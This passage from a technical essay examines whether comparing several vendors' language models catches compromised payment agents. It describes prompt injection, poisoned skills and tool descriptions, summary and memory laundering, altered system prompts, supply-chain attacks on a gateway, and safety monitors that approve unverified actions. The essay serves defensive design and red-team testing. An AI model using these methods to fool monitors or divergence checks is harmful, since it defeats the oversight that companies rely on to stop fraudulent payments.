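Even when an attack of this kind compromises every model, their outputs may differ in other ways. When the attack imitated a model's own template, the share of user tasks completed fell from 50.9% to 28.3% for Qwen-3, but only from 78.4% to 67.9% for GLM-4.5. If both models obey the attacker but only one also processes the invoice, comparing all their tool calls will reveal the difference, but a check of only the final payment may miss it.

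A shared tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, could also cause several models to fail together. The tokeniser determines which strings count as template markers, so if a company's input filter misses a marker, it may reach every model whose tokeniser recognises it. The *ChatInject* experiments don't establish that this attack works, because they varied the template without isolating the tokeniser. Flaws in templates and tokenisers corrupt the models' outputs but do not affect how those outputs are compared.

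### Serving software

An *inference server* is the program that loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests. Unrelated models can run on the same server software, and servers with different names can contain the same code.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, by Avi Lumelsky, describes a flaw of the second kind, which The Hacker News covered in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025). Several servers accepted messages over a network without checking who had sent them, and unpacked them in a way that let the sender run code. Developers had copied the unsafe part from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used server, opened with a note that its code came from vLLM, another such server.

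Meta fixed the flaw in its Llama Stack in October 2024. Fixes for vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025, and one for Modular's Max Server in June. When Oligo published its account, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none. For at least seven months, an attacker could have studied Meta's fix and looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

Oligo Security demonstrated the attack by running its own code on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of exposed connections of the relevant type on the public internet, some apparently belonging to working inference servers. It does not report that criminals used the flaw. Someone who can run code on the server could probably change a model's answers, but Oligo reports no case of this.

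A flaw shared by the vendors' serving software also doesn't let an attacker compromise a whole panel in one step. The attacker has to break into each vendor's servers separately, whereas a poisoned invoice reaches all three models by itself. If one of the three break-ins fails, the outputs differ and the check raises an alarm. A company that runs three open models on its own machines loses this protection, because one break-in may be enough. If the comparison runs on those machines too, the attacker may be able to corrupt it as well.

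Buyers of closed models usually can't tell which server software a vendor uses. According to Oligo, the developers of SGLang, one such program, name xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among its adopters. The list doesn't show which products depend on SGLang, but it makes it plausible that some large vendors use the same server software.

### The gateway

A *gateway* is a program that passes a request to several vendors' models and returns their answers in one format. It saves a panel's operator from writing separate code for each vendor, but it creates a risk because every request and answer goes through one program. Some agent frameworks, which manage an agent's steps and tools, do the same job and carry the same risk.

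An attacker who exploits a flaw to take control of the gateway could change the account number on the invoice before any model sees it, and all three models would then accurately copy the altered number. The attacker could instead rewrite the three answers on their way back. If the gateway runs the divergence check, the attacker could also make it report a match whatever the models had proposed.

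LiteLLM is an open-source gateway and library that users install about 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the developers' build process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces it to Trivy, whose compromise exposed a token that the attackers used to publish the packages.

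The two accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's account is probably the better one, because PyPI runs the index and splits its figure into the time before and after the first report. According to FutureSearch (2026), its team made that report.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. The number of affected companies must be smaller than the download count, since one company's systems can download a package many times. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions of its components, were safe.

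The malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reports that the code changed any request or answer. The incident shows that attackers can get into the gateway, and from there they might also be able to change a panel's answers. A divergence check could not have detected the theft, because the theft did not affect what the models wrote.

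*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers and presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theft of credentials through LiteLLM was such an attack. But many attacks affect more than one layer. If an attacker breaks into one vendor's servers and changes its model's answers, they no longer match the other models' answers, and the comparison catches the attack. Detection by a panel depends on whether the attack changes some outputs and not others.

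Chu also sorted 116 papers by layer and by how quickly each attack takes effect. For the layer that includes the supply chain, Chu found no published defence against attacks that build up over several sessions or that hide in a model's weights or training data. Chu did the sorting alone, so someone else might get different counts, and the survey would not include defences that companies use but don't publish.

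### How often different software products share a flaw

The case for mixing vendors is stronger in ordinary software. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2009), Han, Gao and Deng examined the flaws that a public database recorded for 2007 to see whether comparing different products would expose an attack. They focused on 2,627 entries for application software such as browsers and web servers. Of these, 2,037 concerned a single product. The other 590 described 410 distinct flaws that occurred in several products, but only 29 of them were in products that could replace one another.

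The products in a panel of substitutes would therefore rarely have shared a flaw. When they did, diversity offered much less protection. Han, Gao and Deng found working attack code for 20 of the 29 flaws, and for 14 of those 20, the same code worked on all the affected substitutes. Some of these attacks only crashed a program, which is not the main kind of attack that comparing outputs is meant to catch.

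Running one product on different operating systems was less effective at avoiding shared flaws. Of 137 sampled flaws in products that officially supported several systems, 116 (85%) were present on more than one system. Han and colleagues still expected most attacks to fail on at least one system, because attack code usually depends on details such as memory layout.

This second line of protection mostly disappears with language models. An injection is written in ordinary language that every model on the panel can follow, so attackers don't have to rewrite it for each model as they would machine code. The first line is weaker too. Most of the flaws in the 2007 data were mistakes that one group of programmers made in one product, whereas susceptibility to injection comes from how language models work, so different vendors' models share it. The low rate of shared flaws among substitutes is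 therefore a poor guide to how often one injection will compromise several models.

The study applies more directly to inference servers, which are ordinary software. But even servers with different names can share code. Han and colleagues found that 71 of 111 flaws in Linux systems (64%) affected several versions of Linux, because they all use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. The copied code in *ShadowMQ* is a similar case. Such a comparison doesn't help with the gateway, because a panel normally has only one.

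The study also counted only published flaws, so it excluded zero-days. Nobody knows whether undiscovered flaws are more or less likely than published ones to affect several products.

### A dependency table for three vendors

A company can look for shared components by listing what each model depends on. Suppose it uses two closed models, A and B, through their vendors' services, and runs model C, an open model from a third vendor, on its own vLLM server. The third vendor trained C partly on A's answers. One gateway carries all the traffic and compares the answers.

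| Component | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models that one flaw could affect | What the flaw could corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or teacher | its own | its own | its own base, with A as teacher | A and C | outputs |
| Training data | public web and secret sources | public web and secret sources | public web and A's answers | possibly all | outputs |
| Chat template and tokeniser | secret | secret | public | unknown | outputs |
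| Serving software | secret | secret | vLLM | unknown | outputs |
| Gateway | the company's | the company's | the company's | all | outputs and comparison |
| Comparison code | in the gateway | in the gateway | in the gateway | all | comparison |

The company should treat "unknown" as "all" until a vendor provides evidence to the contrary. A vendor that refuses to name its server software may still confirm whether a particular published flaw affected it.

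The next step is to count the separate steps each attack needs. If C has inherited a weakness from A, one invoice may compromise both, but B's output will still differ and the check will hold the payment. Exploiting a flaw in serving software that the models share requires three break-ins. Poisoned training data works only if the planted behaviour survives three vendors' training and produces the same wrong output each time. The gateway is the most urgent row in this table, even though it is separate from the models, because an attacker can choose the output after a single break-in.

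The arithmetic shows how much the gateway can matter. Let *s* be the share of malicious invoices that silently compromise the panel through the models, and let *g* be the share that arrive while the attacker controls the gateway. If control of the gateway always leads to a silent compromise, the total is

*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*

In the earlier example with independent models, *s* was 0.1%. If *g* is 1% (an invented figure), the total is about 1.1%, or 11 times as high. Even if no injection could fool the models, the total would still be 1%, and adding a fourth vendor behind the same gateway would not bring it below that.

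Moving the comparison to a separate machine would protect the comparison code, but the code would still compare whatever answers the gateway delivered. The company could instead connect to each vendor separately, so that no single program handles all three answers before the comparison. It would then have to check that the three connections don't rely on the same library. LiteLLM warned that some users had the malicious version because another package they used had installed it. The table therefore has to include the packages that other packages install.

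## Checking the context that every model trusts

*Trusted context* is material the system treats as reliable, such as system prompts, summaries, stored memory and tool descriptions. A company could connect to each vendor separately and audit every package it installs, but still give all three models the same wrong account number if an attacker has altered this context. Each model may then read the context accurately, follow its instructions properly and propose paying the attacker.

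The attacks in the previous sections make part of the system malfunction, for instance when a model obeys a stranger or a server runs a stranger's code. A more resistant model helps against injections but not against a false premise, because a model that copies a false account number from its context is working as intended. Better models can even make the attack harder to notice, because their outputs agree more often. If three models each copy the number accurately 90% of the time, independently, all three give the same false number in 73% of cases. At 99% accuracy, they do so in 97%.

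### A summary with a false account number

Suppose the supplier's file has grown to 80 pages of contracts, letters and old invoices. Sending all of it to three vendors is expensive, so the company has one model summarise the file and gives the panel only the summary and the payment rules.

1. A thief slips an unsigned letter into the file. It announces that the supplier has changed banks and gives the account number 20559314. The genuine invoice gives 10482736.
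2. The summarising model finds both numbers and keeps the one in the letter, which has the later date.
3. It writes that €4,200 is due to account 20559314. The summary doesn't mention the letter or the other number.
4. Models A, B and C read the summary, and each proposes paying €4,200 to account 20559314.
5. The divergence check compares the payment fields, finds no difference and releases the money.

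The letter contains no instructions to any model, so a filter that looks for injected commands won't flag it. A, B and C were given only a summary, which left out the conflict between the letter and the old number. If each had read the whole file, one of them might have kept the old number or pointed out the conflict, and the check would have held the payment.

The payment therefore depended on the only model that read the file itself. If 10% of malicious files get past the summarising model, the panel passes about 100 in 1,000, however many models read the summary. The three independent readers in the earlier example would pass 1 in 1,000.

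*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of loss formally. Let *T*(*t*) be the set of security labels attached to a text *t*, and let *φ* be a model's summary, paraphrase or translation of it. *Semantic laundering* occurs when

*T*(*φ*(*t*)) ⊂ *T*(*t*)

which means that the new version has lost at least one label although the content survives. The paper's example is a label for a confidential project, but a note that a number came from an unsigned letter can disappear in the same way.

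*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim looks well supported after passing through a tool or a model. By the paper's definition, the tool or model adds support only if it provides a new observation or a new validated way to reason from the old ones. The summary of the supplier's file provides neither, and neither do three models that repeat the account number in the summary.

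### What happens when the warning disappears

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how much such a label affects models that act as safety monitors. Each monitor had to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. Each action came with a note claiming that it was authorised. One version of the note marked the claim as unverified and named the agent that had made it, while the other stated only that the action was authorised. The monitors should have refused in both cases, because nobody had checked the claim.

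| Monitor | Approved with the "unverified" mark | Approved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

In a panel of the first three monitors, GPT-4o-mini would approve 48% of the actions with the mark and DeepSeek only 6%, so the two would disagree on at least 42% of the actions and the check would raise an alarm. Without the mark, the three monitors would all approve the same action at least 95.5% of the time (97.5% + 98.5% + 99.5% − 200%), and the check would raise no alarm.

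Adding Llama would produce an alarm on about 40% of the unmarked risky actions, so variety can sometimes help. But Llama also refused about 30% of unmarked safe requests, so it would disagree with the other models almost as often on safe requests as on risky ones.

Ordinary processing removes the "unverified" mark even without an attacker. Hu had two other models grade the output of summarisers and of *memory compressors*, which shorten notes for storage. The summarisers dropped the unverified status in 10% to 13% of outputs, and the compressors in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. In a full chain of summariser, compressor and monitor, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when they received the original mark.

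A better summariser helped only partly. It preserved the wording about status 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Some monitors continued to approve unverified claims even when told to reject them, and others began refusing legitimate requests.

### False facts and surviving instructions

A summary can also carry over an instruction that an attacker planted in the source, but obvious commands often fail. *SEAL* (2026) tested three common kinds of direct command over several rounds of interaction. The commands often worked on Llama-3.1-8B in the first round, but worked far less often after that. Qwen-2.5 and o3-mini mostly resisted them throughout.

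A false fact looks much less suspicious to a model. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 95% of the hardest false claims when they appeared alone, but only 25% when they came with fabricated evidence that had been refined over five rounds. Even for the easiest claims, the figure fell from over 99% to 63%. A false account number for a supplier is probably even harder to spot, because a model can't check it against general knowledge.

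Models vary in how readily they repeat a false fact. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) gave six models poisoned passages. On one set of questions, open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 frequently repeated the planted answer, while gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer. A panel that combined these models would often have raised an alarm, but the alarm would be less useful if gpt-5-mini also often declined to answer from unpoisoned documents.

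The difference between facts and instructions matters less if the summary presents the attacker's instruction as the user's own. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied this in nine coding agents, which summarise their conversation when it grows too long, discard the original and continue from the summary. Five of them turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, in a way that lets text from a file pass for the user's words. The other four keep each message labelled with its speaker's role.

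Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in material an agent had read, and counted an attempt as successful if the summary recorded the approval as the user's instruction. Of the 15 attempts on each of the five agents that use plain text, 87% to 100% succeeded, while none succeeded on the other four agents.

Changing the model made almost no difference to the success rate. In a separate test on one of the vulnerable agents, attempts succeeded 69%, 68% and 67% of the time with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu. Summarising the conversation again did not remove the planted text, and the success rate was the same after five rounds. Comparing the outputs of three vendors' models would therefore give little protection if the same software prepared the text for all of them.

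The agents then treated the false instruction much like a real one. When the summary contained a planted instruction to leave a certain file alone, a new agent avoided the file in 92% of its plans, compared with 98% when the user had really given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. If three models review code using such a summary, all of them may skip the flawed file and report that the code is sound.

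Agents were more careful when the forged user approval was for a suspicious command. An agent ran the command in 5 of 5 attempts in short conversations, but in only 2 of 5 in long ones. The results were the same when the approval was real, so the agent was wary of the command and had not noticed the forgery. A panel might still disagree about an action that looks dangerous, but an ordinary payment of €4,200 is unlikely to cause the same hesitation.

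### Altered system prompts

Summaries are one kind of trusted context. The table shows four others that a panel may share.

| Trusted context | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | Which models read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the developer's staff, and anyone who breaks into the place that stores it | until somebody restores the old version | all models that get the same prompt |
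| Retrieved documents | anyone who can add to the collection, which for web search means almost anyone | until somebody removes the document and updates the index | all models that search the collection, when a request brings the document up |
| Stored memory | often the agent itself, using whatever it has read | across sessions, until somebody corrects or deletes it | all models that share the memory |
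| Tool and skill descriptions | the publisher, who may be a stranger | as long as the tool or skill stays installed | all models that use it |

The system prompt has the fewest writers, but it affects every request. Suppose the company's payment rules there require the models to hold any invoice whose account differs from the one on file. Somebody changes the rule so that the models use the account on the invoice instead. All three models then follow what looks like company policy and propose paying the thief's account, and no invoice needs to contain an injection.

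Somebody made an unauthorised change of this kind to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI reported that the bot's prompt was altered at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor the bot around the clock.

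According to Newsday (2025), an xAI employee made the change to Grok's instructions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok kept bringing up South African racial politics for a few hours, even when a user asked about a baseball player's statistics. The case shows that someone inside a company can alter trusted instructions, but it involved a single chatbot, so it doesn't show that anyone defeated a panel. Users also noticed quickly because the answers were plainly off topic, and an altered payment rule would not be so obvious.

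In July 2025, Grok posted extremist content after another change outside the model. xAI, quoted by Wccftech, blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which was active for 16 hours and "independent of the underlying language model". Replacing the model would not have fixed that fault.

One break-in can also let an attacker change the instructions for many models. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recounts a test on 28 February 2026 in which an AI agent from the security firm CodeWall got into the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. The agent could then change 95 system prompts. BeyondMachines reports that the prompts and model settings covered 12 types of model, and that a single database command could have rewritten the prompts.

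The same database held 3.68 million passages that Lilli could retrieve for its answers, so an intruder could have changed both the instructions and the evidence. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. A company that stores the prompts for its whole panel of models in one database runs the same risk, even if it buys each model from a different vendor.

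### Shared retrieval results

An attacker can often plant a false document without access to the company's own systems. A supplier can upload a letter to a shared folder, and anyone can publish a web page. If the system searches once and gives the results to A, B and C, any false document in them reaches all three.

Genuine documents in the same collection give only limited protection. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested biomedical questions with one planted document in the collection. The attack worked 78% of the time when the collection held one correct document and 63% when it held five. In another example, about a plane crash, GPT-5 chose the planted account over real news coverage because the fabrication was more detailed.

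*ADMIT* (2025) found that planted passages could reverse fact-checking verdicts from open, commercial and reasoning models, even when the search returned only one of them. The explanations from the more advanced reasoning models still contained some caution. A check would miss this caution if it compared only the verdicts. Comparing the explanations might detect it, but comparing free text also produces false alarms.

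If each model ran its own search, the models wouldn't share a single set of results, but their searches may still have the same gaps. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend products in response to 215 prompts. The two providers' models chose quite different brands. On average, about 35% of the brands recommended by either provider's models were recommended by both, compared with 50% to 61% when the same model answered the same prompt twice.

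The two providers' omissions were more alike. In 7,763 cases, neither provider usually recommended a relevant brand. In 7,313 of these (94%), the brand was typically absent from both providers' search material and answers. Jack and colleagues sorted the failures into three stages: the brand never came up, it came up in the search but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The two providers failed at the same stage in 95.1% of cases.

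That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all failures were at the stage where the brand never came up, and chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. The simple form of the *κ* measure introduced earlier is only 0.29. In the 450 cases where at least one provider had come across the brand, the two failed at the same stage in just 14.9%.

No attacker was involved, and many of the missing brands were small regional firms that few shoppers would expect to see. Comparing a panel's outputs can't reveal omissions like these if every model makes them. If the supplier has published a warning about forged letters and no search finds it, all three models may propose the payment.

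### Stored memory

Some agents save notes for later use, such as a supplier's bank details. An attacker who gets one false note saved can affect every later payment that relies on it, long after the document that introduced it is gone.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a small coding assistant with a false claim that a project had switched its database to MongoDB. The claim came from the web, which the system treated as a low-trust source. With an ordinary memory, which stored the claim, the assistant gave the wrong answer every time. A memory that weighted claims by how much the system trusted their source prevented this every time. But when the claim came through a trusted tool, the attack again worked every time, unless the memory also tracked where the tool had got the claim.

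Tracking sources can block true corrections. When a true correction came from the low-trust web, the ordinary memory accepted it and answered correctly, while the source-tracking memory kept the old, wrong answer. A payment system that tracks sources could similarly keep the old account details for a supplier that really has changed banks.

A panel can make its own memory less reliable by storing its agreement as evidence. Suppose the system stores account 20559314 with a note that three models agreed on it. Next month, each model treats the note as confirmation, although all three had copied the number from one summary. The design in *PerMIT* (2026) avoids this mistake by keeping summaries untrusted when an agent writes them to memory, and by not counting repeated content as independent endorsement. The company should record the letter as the source of the number and should not count the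 panel's agreement as evidence for it.

### Tool descriptions and skills

A tool description tells a model what a tool does and when to use it. A *skill* is a larger package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. The agent reads both as guidance from its own system, although a stranger may have written them.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and compares how four platforms handle extensions. It lists a marketplace review for GitHub Copilot and none for Claude Code, Cursor or OpenAI Codex. It also describes attacks in which a publisher changes a tool after the user has approved it, so one inspection at installation is not enough. If an attack gets the agent to change its own settings or memory, removing the tool does not undo that change.

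The same poisoned skill can work on several vendors' models. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) started with 100 skills from a public sharing site. They first added openly malicious instructions, which failed on every model they tried. They then had software rewrite the skills so that the harmful step looked like part of the normal work. Each attempt paired one task with one poisoned skill and succeeded if the agent ran the attacker's script.

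They developed the poisoned skills against GLM-4.7 and then used them, unchanged, on three other models.

| Model | Attack success rate with the unchanged skills |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% |

A panel of these three models would have run the script unanimously in at most 35.8% of attempts. The rate could be as low as zero given only the averages, and it would be 14% if the models acted independently. Skills that Jia and colleagues refined against newer models worked 28.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 29.2% on Claude Opus 4.6, so stronger models reduced the risk but did not remove it.

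These results differ from the case of the false account number in the summary because a model can still refuse to run the script, so using a variety of models gives some protection against poisoned skills. It gives less protection if the skill contains no suspicious action, only a false statement such as an outdated rule for choosing between two accounts.

### Trust passed between stages

Summaries, memories and tools pass material from one stage of a system to the next. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term *trust inheritance* for cases where a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it independently. The later component can then treat a mistake or an attack as trustworthy just because an earlier stage passed it on.

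Schwarz catalogued 41 patterns of risk, most from tests on commercial models in August and September 2025. In some, a model inferred an instruction from indirect hints and acted as if somebody had authorised it. In others, an instruction stayed in the conversation and took effect several turns later. The tests used only text and the models had no access to tools, so the results show how models interpret such material but don't measure how much damage would result in a working system.

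Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested attacks on a system of six agents that pass work between them to analyze financial documents. An orchestrator divides up the work, and the other five agents handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 routes of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

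| How the attack enters or spreads | Number of routes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own input | 3 | 19% |
| Tool outputs, including retrieved documents | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the others | 3 | 28% |

Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack, even though their system prompts included instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Filters on incoming documents can't inspect messages between agents, because those messages start inside the system. If the retrieval agent passes a corrupted finding to the compliance agent, the compliance agent treats it as a report from another agent rather than as an outside document.

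The rates are probably too high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy tested each route on three models from 2024 and reported only the highest rate of the three. Without the other two rates, the figures also don't show how often one text would have compromised all three models.

The six agents also do different tasks in sequence, whereas a panel's models do the same task in parallel. A company that combines the two designs might use three models for compliance and one for everything before it. The panel could then catch a mistake that only one compliance model makes, but all three would start from whatever the retrieval agent passed on.

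One of the 14 routes targets the step where the orchestrator combines the agents' results, and it succeeded in 28% of attempts. A panel has a similar step if the company asks another language model to decide whether the three proposals agree. Text inside a proposal could then influence that decision. Ordinary code that compares the account fields character by character does not have this weakness, but it would still pass three proposals that all contain account number 20559314.

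## Testing the whole system against an adaptive attacker

A company can measure how often its own panel would pass such proposals by attacking the system before a thief does. The test has to cover the gateway, the summariser and the comparison code as well as the models, because some of the attacks described so far never need to fool a model. It has six steps:

1. Fix what the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see and change.
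2. Run harmless invoices and record how often the models disagree.
3. Send each attack, unchanged, through the complete system.
4. Count the attacks that succeed without an alarm.
5. Repeat the runs.
6. Let the tester study the check and change the attacks to get past it.

Testing each model separately is not a substitute for the third step. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the share of attacks that beat two defences on the same input as

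*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that beat each defence alone, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Separate tests supply *p*₁ and *p*₂ but not *ρ*.

### Fixing the goal and the access

The attacker's goal should be a harmless *marker action* that software can recognise. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, counts an attack as successful only if it leaves physical evidence, such as a new file, in an isolated copy of the system. For the invoice system, the marker can be a payment to an account number the tester made up. A dummy bank records the payment without moving any money. Since the number appears nowhere else, a model is very unlikely to propose it by accident.

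Software can judge whether an attack succeeded more dependably than a language model can. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on 19 models both ways and found an average success rate of 19.6% with a model as judge and 15.4% with programs that checked the results. The paper's rule for the judge is still worth using for anything a program can't check. Under that rule, an agent that notices or quotes the planted text is not compromised unless the text changes what it does.

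The tester must also decide how much the attacker knows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who have a model's weights, attackers who see its output probabilities, and attackers who see only the finished text. The last is the realistic case for closed models. They also assume, as security researchers usually do, that the attacker has plenty of computing power, so that the test measures the defence rather than the attacker's computing limits.

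For the invoice system, the tester might control the invoice and any letters from the supplier, know that the check compares four fields, and learn after each attempt whether the payment went out. A real thief would usually know less, and a failed attempt might alert the company, so the test will favour the attacker. Small differences in access can matter. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks were stronger when the attacker could read the target model's reasoning.

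Nguyen and colleagues ran every task in its own container, a sealed software environment, with restricted network access. A company can run its tests the same way, using a copy of its records, separate passwords, and outgoing connections only to the three vendors. The closed models still run on the vendors' machines, so the test invoices should contain invented data.

### Recording ordinary disagreement

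Before attacking the system, the tester runs a large batch of harmless invoices through it. The batch should include difficult cases, such as faded scans, foreign currencies and suppliers that really have changed banks. The tester uses one part of the batch to set the threshold and the rest to measure false alarms, because a threshold will perform better on the invoices used to tune it than on new ones. The settings then stay fixed until the test is over.

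Chu found that most published evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate work it flags. Chu points out that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is of little use if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

### One group of attacks for each cause of agreement

The attacks should cover each of the ways in which a panel can miss a compromise.

| Cause of agreement | What the tester changes | What varies between attempts |
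|---|---|---|
| Universal injection | the invoice that all three models read | the wording, its place in the invoice and the technique |
| Shared component | the gateway or the comparison code | which component fails and how many proposals it alters |
| Corrupted context | the summary, stored memory, search results or payment rules | where the false account number enters |
| Change below the threshold | one model's proposal | the size of the change and the field it affects |

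A good starting point for universal injections is attacks that have already broken the panel's most resistant model, since those transfer best.

The tester can run the shared-component group without exploiting a real flaw, by installing modified components. One is a version of the gateway that replaces the account number in one proposal or in all three, and the other is a version of the comparison code that always reports a match. When the gateway alters one proposal and the comparison code is unmodified, the check should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, either the check or the test is broken.

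A test can give misleading results if its faults or attacks never take effect. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that decides which commands an agent may run, and included 32 cases with deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. After a change to the software, one kind of fault silently stopped taking effect. The measured rate of safe failures fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system was no worse. The tester should therefore confirm that the fault happened in every attempt. Jing also left five attacks out of the headline figures because their commands could never have run, so blocking them was not evidence that the system worked. In the invoice test, the equivalent is planted text that the scanner crops out before any model reads it.

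Everything in the test except the simulated fault should be real. Jing first modelled the sandbox, the layer that confines an agent's actions, and assumed that blocking changes to a file also blocks its deletion. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, one deleted a decoy file on another drive without any warning. The tests uncovered four defects in Jing's system that design reviews had missed.

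### Three measures and a worked example

An attempt is one attack sent once through the whole system. To calculate what share of successful attacks the check catches, the tester needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on the alarm. Here, an attack succeeds if at least one proposal in the system ends up with the change that the tester planted. The three measures are then:

- **Silent-compromise rate:** successful attacks that raise no alarm, divided by all attempts.
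- **Share of successful attacks caught:** successful attacks that raise an alarm, divided by all successful attacks.
- **False-alarm rate:** harmless inputs that raise an alarm, divided by all harmless inputs.

If the check passes three proposals and only C's is wrong, the software may happen to send A's, in which case the thief gets nothing. The tester should still count this as a silent compromise, because the thief would have succeeded if the software had sent C's.

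All the counts below are invented. In the attack rows, the alarms are those on successful attacks.

| Test group | Attempts | Successful attacks | Alarms | Silent compromises | Silent-compromise rate | Share caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal injection | 300 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Shared component | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 66.7% | 33.3% | – |
| Corrupted context | 300 | 240 | 36 | 204 | 68.0% | 15.0% | – |
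| Change below the threshold | 300 | 120 | 108 | 12 | 4.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Harmless invoices | 1,000 | – | 30 | – | – | – | 3.0% |

The company should not combine the attack rows into a single rate. Together they give a silent-compromise rate of 25% (236 of 930), but if the tester had run only 30 attempts with corrupted context, and about the same share of those had succeeded silently, the combined rate would have been 8%. The panel would be just as vulnerable, so the combined rate mostly reflects how many attempts of each attack the tester chose to run.

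The percentages in the shared-component row mean little for the same reason. The tester ran three faults ten times each, and each fault gave the same result every time, so the useful finding is which faults the check caught. It caught the gateway that altered one proposal, but missed the gateway that altered all three and the comparison code that always reported a match. The test can't show how often such faults will occur in practice.

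The check catches some attacks by chance. If 3% of harmless invoices trigger an alarm because a model misreads a field, roughly 3% of compromised invoices will trigger one for the same reason. That would explain about 7 of the 36 alarms in the corrupted-context row. A check with a high false-alarm rate can therefore appear to catch many attacks that it doesn't detect.

### What 300 attempts without a silent compromise can show

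The universal-injection row looks perfect, but 300 attempts are not many. If the true silent-compromise rate is *r* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no silent compromises in 300 attempts is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰

When *r* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so a panel that lets through 1% of these attacks would still pass the test about one time in 20. Passing the test rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. After *n* attempts without a silent compromise, the 95% upper limit on *r* is roughly 3/*n*.

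The 100% in the share-caught column is even weaker evidence, because it is based on only 45 successful attacks. By the same calculation, the check could be missing up to 6.4% of successful attacks.

The 1% limit also assumes 300 separate attacks. If the tester wrote 30 texts and ran each ten times, and each text gave the same result every time, those 300 attempts contain no more information than 30, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Repeats help find attacks that work only some of the time, but they can't replace a larger variety of attacks.

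A limit on the leak rate estimated from a sample of attacks applies only to similar attacks, and a real attacker doesn't pick at random from the tester's collection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter on a model's outputs prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the leak rate would be below 0.02%, but only for the kinds of attacks that the tester's program tends to write.

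### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing and tuning the attack for each one. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

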